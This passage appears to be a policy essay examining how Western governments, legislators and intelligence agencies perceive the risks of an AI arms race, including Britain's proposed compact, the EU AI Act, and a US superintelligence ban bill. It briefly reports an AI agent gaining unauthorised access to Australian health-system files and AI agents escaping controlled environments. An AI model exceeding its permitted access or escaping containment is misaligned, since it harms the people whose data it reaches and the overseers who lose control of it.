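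Much of Narayan's speech was about dependence. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* quotes him as refusing to accept a Britain that relied on technologies "it cannot understand or control". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reported that his lobbying had only just persuaded the White House to lift a ban on British access to the latest American models. The AI Security Institute can test a frontier model only if an American company, and now also the American government, lets it.

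Burnham based his "tipping point" warning to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November on a letter from the institute. Its scientists were highly uncertain, but they pointed to the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

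Burnham proposed that the G20 agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government's own account, gives its four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

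This is a serious warning about speed, but the government's account does not mention military AI or rivalry between states. Burnham blamed the pace on the technology and on the companies, two of whose leaders he had phoned that weekend. He therefore only partly passes the first test, because he sees that AI is advancing too fast for safety but has not publicly said that governments are among those pushing it.

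The compact might still make a race safer. If the race is a trust dilemma, independent checks on American and Chinese developers would give each government a reason to expect restraint from the other. But both countries would have to consent to such checks, and Trump has dismissed international guardrails. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press. The leaders' summit that is supposed to approve the compact is also a year away, in November 2027, and Burnham said the world could not wait that long.

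On the third test, Burnham has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. On the fourth, the British institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. Most of that is for Britain's own protection. No British minister has publicly delayed a weapon to slow an arms race, and Britain has no frontier language model of its own to hold back.

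When an interviewer asked Narayan about human extinction two days after Burnham's appearance, he said he was "incredibly worried about it" (LBC, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). In the same answer, he warned against being "beholden to companies elsewhere" and argued that the long-term solution was to build AI in Britain. Ministers would find a British company easier to regulate, but it would not obviously be safer under the same competitive pressure.

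### NATO

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, and the allies revised it in July 2024. Members promised to follow six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. Governability means much the same as in the Pentagon's 2020 principles, including the ability to switch a system off. The allies later set up a review board to help put the principles into practice, and the 2024 revision called for an alliance-wide testing network.

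The allies wanted AI to keep their technological edge. They recognised that it would make threats arrive faster, but the public summaries of both strategies attribute those threats to adversaries. The allies did not discuss how Russia or China might react to NATO's own adoption of AI. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that supports the alliance, is more open about the risks of NATO's own use of AI. It expects AI to become central to how NATO fights within a decade, and finds that this leaves more room for human error and miscalculation, although it does not create entirely new kinds of weakness.

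Since then NATO has concentrated on buying faster. In 2025 it acquired the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning tool from the American company Palantir, about six months after defining what it needed. That June its leaders agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, and adopted a plan to bring new technology into service within two years.

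NATO partly passes the third test because it has a task and rules for preventing accidents, but it relies on each member to carry out those rules. Publicly, it fears losing its advantage and does not name the risk of racing. The alliance is also in a poor position to worry about depending on the United States, its largest member.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is one of the world's strictest laws on civilian AI, but it deliberately excludes systems that states or companies develop or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Lawmakers' stated reasons were that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law was a better framework for controlling lethal force. The Act therefore does not cover software that only picks targets for an army, even though it classes software that sorts job applicants as high-risk.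 A military system falls under the Act if somebody also uses it for civilian work.

The Act does cover the frontier competition. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the dangers, which lawmakers said include loss of control, and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, and the EU accepted that some might release products there later or not at all. Because it accepted that disadvantage, the EU partly passes the fourth test. Its stated aim was to protect health, safety and rights, and it gave no theory of how states race, so it is reducing the danger of an arms race without having named it.

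The EU has also accepted a military limit in one area. Since 2021 its European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, has refused to fund lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" over decisions to strike people. The limit covers only this fund, so member states can still develop such weapons with national money.

Europe's defence plans of 2025 aimed to catch up. In March the European Commission presented a programme to raise as much as €800 billion for defence, including €150 billion in loans, and the accompanying white paper, *Readiness 2030*, listed AI among the gaps to fill. An October roadmap added a shared drone defence system. The Commission feared a Russian attack and an American withdrawal. Greater independence from American suppliers might also make restraint easier, since Europe could enforce its rules without worrying that Washington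 would retaliate by withholding weapons, though the Commission has not given this as a reason for rearming.

Outsiders count Europe as a competitor too. In 2023, British ministers wrote that technological competition had accelerated, and their examples included the European Chips Act and its American equivalent.

### France and Germany

France renounced fully autonomous weapons early. In April 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not let a machine acting with full autonomy and beyond human control decide over life and death. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee refined this position. It advised France to give up weapons that could change their own rules of action without a person's approval, allow partly autonomous weapons under conditions, and keep researching so that French forces could defend themselves against enemies without such scruples.

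France seems to have given up little by renouncing weapons that can rewrite their own orders, because it kept the kind of autonomy its armed forces were most likely to want. A weapon that rewrites its orders would be useless to a commander who wants them carried out, and the committee itself objected that it would break the chain of command.

French ministers mainly worry about being left behind. In 2024 Parly's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, created an agency for defence AI. He warned that the armed forces would drop out of the leading group unless they established themselves in the field. France fears depending on others as much as it fears losing, and wants its own chips, computers and models for secret work.

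Germany was the most blunt about the arms race. In 2021 the broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, whether the world was in an AI arms race, and he replied, "We're right in the middle of it." His ministry had held two international conferences, in 2019 and 2020, on how arms control could cope with new technology. The coalition that took office at the end of 2021 rejected weapons completely outside human control and promised to work for an international ban on them.

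Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany created a €100 billion fund for its armed forces, and in 2025 changed its constitution so that most defence spending no longer counts towards its borrowing limit. German companies now make AI-guided attack drones, and one company, Helsing, has supplied them to Ukraine. German officials may still have believed what Maas said, but the invasion had made the risk of losing more urgent and visible than the predicted risk of racing.

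Germany passes the first test because of Maas, and the conferences count partly towards the second and third. France warns more clearly of uncontrolled weapons than of competition, and has an ethics committee to advise on those weapons.

### Canada

The Canadian defence department published an AI strategy in March 2024 to make the armed forces "AI-enabled" by 2030. The department admitted that its AI projects were fragmented and that it was poorly prepared to adopt the technology. Ethics, safety and trust form one of the strategy's five areas of work, and the others are fielding systems, changing the organisation, training people and forming partnerships. The department's main worry was that Canadian forces might fall behind better-equipped allies and be unable to operate alongside them.

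Canada went further in December 2019, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to support international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. This made a specific official responsible for a task that would reduce the risk of an arms race, but Trudeau did not repeat the instruction to the minister's successor two years later. Canada has also had an AI safety institute since 2024, with C$50 million for its first five years.

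Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, has made dependence the central issue. At Davos in January 2026 he urged middle powers to act together, and said that on AI Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies that own most of the data centres. He was describing a contest between larger powers that could harm a country whoever won, but the harm he had in mind was subordination, not an accident or a war. Canada partly passes the third test, through its institute. On the fourth, it has given up little and is raising its military spending.

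### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia has direct experience of frontier AI going wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health system, and reached public and non-public files. The authorities have found no sign that it opened patients' records. The government learned of the breach only months later.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations in September that this was unacceptable. ABC Color's *Albanese reclama ante la ONU "salvaguardas" para la IA* (2026) reported that he also cited AI companies' own leaders, who had warned about developing the technology too fast without safeguards. In November his government announced a dedicated regulator and mandatory reporting of breaches. It plans to put binding safety and security rules into law in 2027 for every frontier AI company operating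 in Australia.

Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, connected these dangers to rivalry between states in a speech to the Senate on 24 November. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* quoted her as saying that the United States and China were competing "with less regard for the guardrails that once kept competition from tipping into conflict". In the text she released beforehand, Wong said Australia would help ensure that the race for advanced AI "does not reward speed over prudence". The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* reported that she compared this effort to Australia's work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

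Wong described the risk of racing more precisely than Burnham did six days later. She said the problem is what the race rewards, so the solution has to change the competitors' incentives as well as their technology. She had been worried about military uses of AI for at least a year. In September 2025 she told the UN Security Council that using AI in nuclear weapons and uncrewed systems endangered humanity's future. She argued that human judgement and conscience had so far limited the danger of nuclear war, but that AI has neither and could cause escalation without warning (Kommersant, 2025).

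Her government's practical plans are narrower. Wong also said that Australia could not wait for international treaties, according to El Balad (2026), an Egyptian news site. National rules can take effect sooner, but they govern what OpenAI does in Australia and have much less effect on how fast it works in California. Australia is also taking part in the military competition, and the planned regulator would not change that. In 2025 it ordered a fleet of Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines for A$1.7 billion from the Australian branch of Anduril, an American company, and it develops AI and autonomous systems with Britain and the United States under the AUKUS pact.

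### Do middle powers see the danger more clearly because they cannot win?

| | Names the risk of racing? | Studies it? | Gives someone the task? | Accepts a cost? | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Partly | Yes, through RAND Europe | Partly, for frontier AI | Money for testing | Losing to Russia, dependence |
| NATO | Not in its public summaries | No major public study | Only for responsible use | Little | Losing its edge |
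| EU | No, only loss of control | No major public study | Yes, for large civilian models | Rules on developers, a limit on its defence fund | Losing to Russia, dependence |
| France | Partly, for autonomous weapons | Only autonomous weapons | Advice from an ethics committee | Gave up fully autonomous weapons | Losing, dependence |
| Germany | Yes, in 2021 | Partly, through conferences | Partly, through diplomacy | Little of its own | Losing to Russia |
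| Canada | Partly | No major public study | Partly, for frontier AI | Little | Dependence, falling behind allies |
| Australia | Yes | No major public study | Partly, with a regulator planned | Rules on developers planned for 2027 | Racing, dependence |

A country that cannot win an AI race plausibly finds it easier to see the race's dangers. Wong has no national AI champion to protect, so her call not to put speed before prudence does not slow an Australian company. Middle powers also suffer from failures they had no part in causing, as Australia did. Hegseth recognized much the same danger in January 2026 but judged that winning was worth the risk.

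It is easier for these governments to be clear about the risks, however, because they would lose less from a slowdown. If every frontier laboratory slowed down by a year, Australians would wait longer for better software, but most of the lost profit and power would be American and Chinese. Military AI, including drones and targeting networks, is a better test of these governments' views because they have a chance of winning that competition, and there they sound much more like Washington. Healey's belief that the fastest adopter will win is close to the view in Hegseth's strategy, and European military spending rose sharply in 2025 while America's fell.

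Germany's priorities changed after Russia attacked Ukraine, although it had no more chance of winning the race to AGI in 2023 than in 2021. This suggests that a country's distance from an enemy may matter more than its inability to win. Australia, which has no war on its continent, speaks most clearly about the risks of racing, while European governments that expect to fight Russia speak mostly about the risks of losing. Canada fits this explanation less well, since it is far from any front but still worries mainly about dependence and keeping up with its allies.

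Rearming does not make these governments hypocrites. As Healey pointed out, drones now kill more people in Ukraine than traditional artillery does. A country that refused to build them would not be safer. Glaser's argument that competing can be the rational choice applies more strongly to Poland than to California. The stronger criticism is that few of these governments have put as much effort into talks and confidence-building as into new weapons. Black and colleagues recommended both faster adoption and confidence-building with China. British ministers have given a cost and a date for the targeting web but have announced nothing as specific for the talks.

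Fear of dependence could make a race worse. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that governments increasingly see reliance on others as a vulnerability and have made strategic autonomy their organising principle. Governments usually respond by building more AI at home. This adds competitors, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors make everyone less careful. The effect is probably small today, because allies are not bitter rivals and Britain has chosen not to spend heavily on a frontier language model. It would grow if these governments decided that buying American models was too risky and began building their own frontier models under pressure to catch up.

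## What do legislators, intelligence agencies and surveyed officials believe?

Members of Congress and Parliament do not have to defend their government's policy, and intelligence agencies are supposed to report dangers that ministers would rather not hear about. But legislators may also sound alarmed to get attention, and agencies to get funding. Many of them publicly express fear of a rival's AI, or of AI itself, but far fewer say that the competition is dangerous.

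### The call for a Manhattan Project

The most explicit call for an AI race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study China. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations, the first of which was a Manhattan Project for AGI. The commissioners wrote that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as MeriTalk reported. The recommendation called for funding, contracts and national priority status at the Pentagon, but did not address how the United States would keep control of any AGI it built.

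Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the armed forces, argued that countries quick to exploit new technology had often shifted the global balance of power. He was describing the risk of losing the race. His argument may be right despite his tie to Palantir, but it requires evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first, and critics thought the commission had offered very little of it.

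The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the project continued after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. A government that starts a crash programme because of a rival's supposed progress may find it hard to stop, even after learning that the progress wasn't real.

### Questions in Congress

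Some members of Congress have also raised the danger of unsafe AI. In June 2025, two Democrats did so even at a hearing on why American AI must lead, held by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing that it was safe. Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report, was one of the witnesses.

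Tokuda considered the possibility that the United States might be careless, which the National Security Commission on AI mostly had not. But a member can ask a question at a hearing without having a settled view or committing to anything.

Votes are better evidence, although they are hard to interpret. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the provision had argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China, so arguments about the Chinese threat do not always persuade lawmakers in Washington. But many senators were worried about children's safety, artists' rights or the powers of their own states, and the vote is weak evidence of what they thought about an arms race.

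Hearings with intelligence chiefs tend to be about adversaries. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes a March 2026 hearing where the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that criminals had used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals and emergency services.

### A Pentagon committee on advanced AI

Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). A version became section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025. By then the committee had been renamed the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general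 intelligence* (2025) reported that AGI was still part of its job.

The law gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. According to Lawfare, an online publication on national-security law, the committee's members are senior defence officials whose duties are to forecast how AI will develop, assess how fast adversaries are progressing, analyse the threats and write policies to reduce the risks.

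This is the closest Congress has come to ordering a study of the race. Senior officials who must compare American and Chinese progress while also considering risk could hardly avoid asking how one affects the other. But the law doesn't explicitly require them to study how China reacts to American decisions. They could comply with a forecast of Chinese capabilities and a separate list of technical hazards. They must also develop policies for adopting AI, so they will be helping to speed up its use while they examine its risks.

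The same act has a provision on waivers of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. The Institute for Law & AI counts this provision among the act's most important for AI. Members of Congress seem to have noticed how much a waiver could weaken the policy.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to restrict AI development. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

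Recklessly breaking some of the bill's rules would be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU presumes a "systemic risk" at about the same level, but Sanders and Casar would halt work that the EU only regulates.

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence may cause trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published before the bill, included AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do already. The version they introduced is narrower and refers to AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Trump added to the confusion by applying the word to AI already in daily use. On 22 September,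 the day before Sanders introduced the bill, he told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Sen. Bernie Sanders mainly blames AI companies. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". But he also told the Associated Press that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require an agreement with China, and compared it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear diplomacy with Mikhail Gorbachev (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

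An earlier Sanders bill describes the race more directly. Its findings, in a text published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quote the heads of several AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. One would expect such statements from people in a trust dilemma, who prefer restraint but fear being the only ones to show it. The statements would also suit an executive who does not want to stop, because the condition has never been met.

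Sanders and Casar's bill would direct American diplomats to seek a ban abroad, but the pause at home would not depend on their success. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. A supporter can reply that American companies lead the field, so pausing them would slow work on the most capable systems first, and that the United States can hardly ask China to stop while rushing ahead itself.

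Few people expect the bill to pass. The Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. When The Standard reported on the bill, both versions had gone to committees, but neither had become law. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors, later urged her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

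Its supporters outside Congress include some employees of the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". An engineer at Google DeepMind thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Some advocates of AI safety withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to make a deal that inspectors could verify and "end the reckless competition".

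Support for a deal with China extends beyond supporters of a ban. Ro Khanna, now the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called in the same week for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". His statement carries some weight because the committee exists mainly to warn about China.

Republicans have tended to join efforts aimed at the technology rather than the race. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that the act's standards for deploying AI agents would be voluntary. Ten House members from both parties also urged their leaders that month to speed up bills on AI oversight. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the members cited AI agents that had escaped controlled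 environments. Legislators can support such bills without deciding whether competition with China made those escapes more likely, which helps explain why the bills attract both parties.

### Warnings in the British Parliament

British legislators raised the arms race earlier, in *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee's December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems. The committee warned that putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons could spur arms races and make a state more likely to use those weapons in a crisis, by accident or on purpose. Like Robert Work, its members were worried about the speed of decisions.

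They wanted the government to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. They also asked for an official definition of autonomous weapons, because ministers could not easily help regulate weapons they had not defined.

The government replied in February 2024 and accepted the least demanding part of the peers' warning. It promised that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, however its strategic systems used AI. This falls short of the ban the peers had asked for, because a prime minister could keep the final decision and still depend on a machine's assessment of an attack. The government also refused to adopt a definition, arguing that a narrow one could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks.

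Concern about superintelligence later spread through Parliament, helped by a campaign by the group ControlAI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed its statement, which warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asked for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The statement was about the technology, but one signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, also argued that only international cooperation could prevent a reckless race for advantage. He is one of the most senior Western defence figures to describe the risk of racing so directly, although he did so long after leaving office.

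The signatures are a poor guide to what Parliament as a whole believes. The two Houses have about 1,450 members, so the signatories were fewer than one in ten even if all of them sat at Westminster. ControlAI also asked legislators to sign, and those who agreed to meet the group were probably more worried than the rest. The demand for legislation has since gained the support of a parliamentary committee, which called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. The bill would regulate developers in Britain but have little effect on the speed of the American and Chinese programmes.

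### The American threat assessment

American intelligence agencies publish an annual assessment of threats to the country. Defense One compared recent editions and found that AI had become much more prominent. In 2024 analysts were concerned about new weapons, fake content and surveillance by authoritarian governments. In 2025 they pointed to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. By 2026 they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and had dropped any meaningful discussion of its role in election interference.

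In its latest report, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) mostly describes China's progress in AI as the threat, and calls China the most capable competitor. It says that leadership in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage", and that other countries' progress is challenging American security and prosperity.

But the analysts also consider it essential that people keep control of the machines, and they want engineers to reduce the risks of autonomy in military and intelligence systems "before they are broadly deployed". They did not mention the strategy Hegseth issued two months earlier, but their advice is hard to reconcile with it.

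The analysts also come close to describing an arms race when they write that the American lead in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". If that is correct, some of the foreign progress that threatens the American lead is a response to it, and extending the lead may provoke more. The analysts do not draw this conclusion, but move directly to China's ambitions.

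They do draw that conclusion about space. They predict that American improvements meant to make satellites safer and more capable "will pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors". They expect rivals to respond with new weapons and more aggressive strategies, which would bring new risks of escalation. They also think Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence, could make Washington more willing to start a fight.

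American intelligence analysts therefore understand security dilemmas and are willing to apply the concept publicly to their own government's programmes, so its absence from the pages on AI cannot be due to ignorance or a rule against discussing American behaviour. The analysts may think AI is different because much of it is civilian and rivals would build it anyway. The assessment also concentrates on threats in the coming year, which leaves little room for a danger that may grow over several. The classified version may contain more, since the public one is short and further briefings are offered in secret.

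### Warnings from the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber-security agencies issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence in cyberspace, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Six officials signed the warning, including the director of cyber security at the US National Security Agency.

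The officials attributed the threat to "malicious actors" who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster. They asked company directors to fix software sooner, replace old systems and limit access to important ones. The officials named no rival state and did not mention a race between countries.

Some of the officials' reasoning resembles arms-race logic. They argued that adversaries are using AI to move faster, so "Defenders must do the same." But unlike rivals in an arms race, defenders can speed up without provoking the other side. A hospital that repairs its software quickly, for example, does not threaten anyone. The danger would be greater if governments applied the same advice to offensive hacking. The officials did not address that question, but they were writing for company boards, not foreign ministries, so their silence is only weak evidence of what they think.

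### Britain's spy chiefs

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has spoken more openly about AI escaping control. In October 2025 he said that his officers had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The Independent (2025) reported that work on the problem had already begun. McCallum said it would be "reckless" to ignore the possibility of harm, though he was not predicting the plot of a Hollywood film. A paper on AI from the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, quoted him and called the likelihood and impact of such a loss of control uncertain.

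McCallum was describing a danger from the technology, while Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, put more emphasis on relations between states when she spoke in Doha on 5 December 2026. She warned of "potentially catastrophic risks", including the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. She also described AI tools as "trained in this time of tension" and thought the combination of AI and tension could bring unprecedented danger, according to Business Standard's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*.

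Metreweli's proposals were more specific than Burnham's public account of his Manchester Compact. She wanted the West and China to agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control", according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), a news report on the speech. Hotlines and incident reporting are classic confidence-building measures, so her proposals imply that she sees a risk that does not depend on China's intentions.

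She also expected AI to start improving itself soon. Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) quotes her as saying, "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone." She argued that a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere. If so, getting ahead of China would not protect Britain from a Chinese mistake, and China would also be exposed to American mistakes.

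Metreweli is unusually well placed to make this argument. She ran MI6's technology branch before becoming chief, and because her job includes spying on China, she is hard to accuse of naivety about it. But she did not publicly say that Western governments' own haste was part of the problem, and MI6 describes itself as an early adopter of AI. Her speech also supported a policy her prime minister had announced five days earlier, so it is not fully independent evidence of what British intelligence believes.

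### Surveys of officials

Surveys can reach officials who have not chosen to speak publicly about an AI arms race, but the useful ones mostly cover other subjects. In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed a representative sample of 690 local officials in the United States. The officials viewed driverless cars more favourably than surgery by autonomous machines. Those who said they were familiar with AI were also more likely to approve of other uses, including military surveillance.

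Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI. A majority supported federal oversight of AI, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about it. The officials expected harm from surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation.

Neither survey reveals much about an arms race. Local officials run schools, roads and police departments and have no part in buying missiles or negotiating with Beijing. The 10 Pentagon officials whom the Government Accountability Office surveyed answered questions about their own projects. Neither survey shows what senior defence officials privately believe.

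Those views would be hard to discover. Senior defence officials are few, busy and often not allowed to discuss their work, so the ones who answered a questionnaire might differ from the rest. The wording would matter too, because an official would probably agree that falling behind China would endanger the country, and might also agree that haste causes accidents. A better question would force a choice, for example whether to delay a drone programme by six months for more testing if China was about to deploy something similar. Even then, the answer would only show what officials say they would do, and they would be answering without a general or minister pressing them to hurry.

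### Studies of national strategies

*Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compared the national AI strategies of the United States, China, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and said it would transform society, although they imagined different futures for it. A government that believes a technology is inevitable has little reason to consider slowing down, so this shared assumption may encourage racing even where nobody uses the word.

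Bareis and Katzenbach interpreted a small number of texts, which governments had written partly to attract investors and reassure voters. Their method can reveal how governments want people to think about AI, but not whether the officials who drafted the strategies believed what they wrote. Counting words across hundreds of documents would give a larger sample but could easily mislead. The word "race" does not appear in the AI section of the 2026 American threat assessment, although it repeatedly describes a contest with China for leadership. Penny Wong used the word in a warning to the Australian Senate, and a simple count would record that as enthusiasm for racing.

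## Why do governments that know the danger keep racing?

Pete Hegseth and Liz Kendall each described part of the risk of racing and then argued for speed. Five explanations could account for this kind of choice:

- Governments would slow down if other states did, but cannot check whether they do.
- They think losing would be worse than anything racing might cause.
- They doubt that the gravest dangers are real or near.
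- Companies that profit from speed have persuaded them.
- The language of a race has hidden the alternatives.

Several of these may be true of the same official, and the mixture probably differs between Washington and London.

### Waiting for the other side

In the earlier example of two rival states, a state that is cautious alone gets the worst result, so even a government that prefers restraint may refuse to go first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised this problem in September 2026 when he called on the AI industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he wanted democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones so that Chinese companies would not speed up while American ones held back. Joe Benton, who had just left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies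 were "trapped in a race" and that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the US government lets its AI companies race unregulated largely because it is competing with China, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). The two governments would therefore have to reach an agreement before any real control of the companies was possible.

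But a government held back only by distrust would welcome talks and fund better ways to check what its rival was doing. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A week earlier, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. Trump may be bargaining, or he may expect China to cheat on any agreement, but neither would be an offer to slow down if China did the same.

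Distrust explains British policy better. Kendall objected to a pause because other countries would exploit it, and Andy Burnham's proposed compact would give governments some assurance about one another's developers.

Waiting may also make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than today's large data centres.

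### Judging that losing would be worse

According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believes all three will see second place as permanent defeat and accept a great deal of danger to avoid it.

Biden's senior officials seem to have known AI's risks but given priority to staying ahead of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists who had spoken to them privately. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the journalists recalled that they calculated every risk "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the early concern in 2021 and 2022 was that anyone might misuse advanced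 AI, and it then narrowed to what China might do with it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" put defeating communism above survival. Schmidt and Wang evidently understood the danger and still wanted to compete. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged the United States to win the AI race. Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

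The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. This may describe Biden's advisers, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's public statements.

### Doubting the danger

In September 2026, Trump called the warnings about AI "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. He was speaking by phone to a conference where Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also thinks the risks are overblown, was on stage. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Some of his advisers doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction,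 harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

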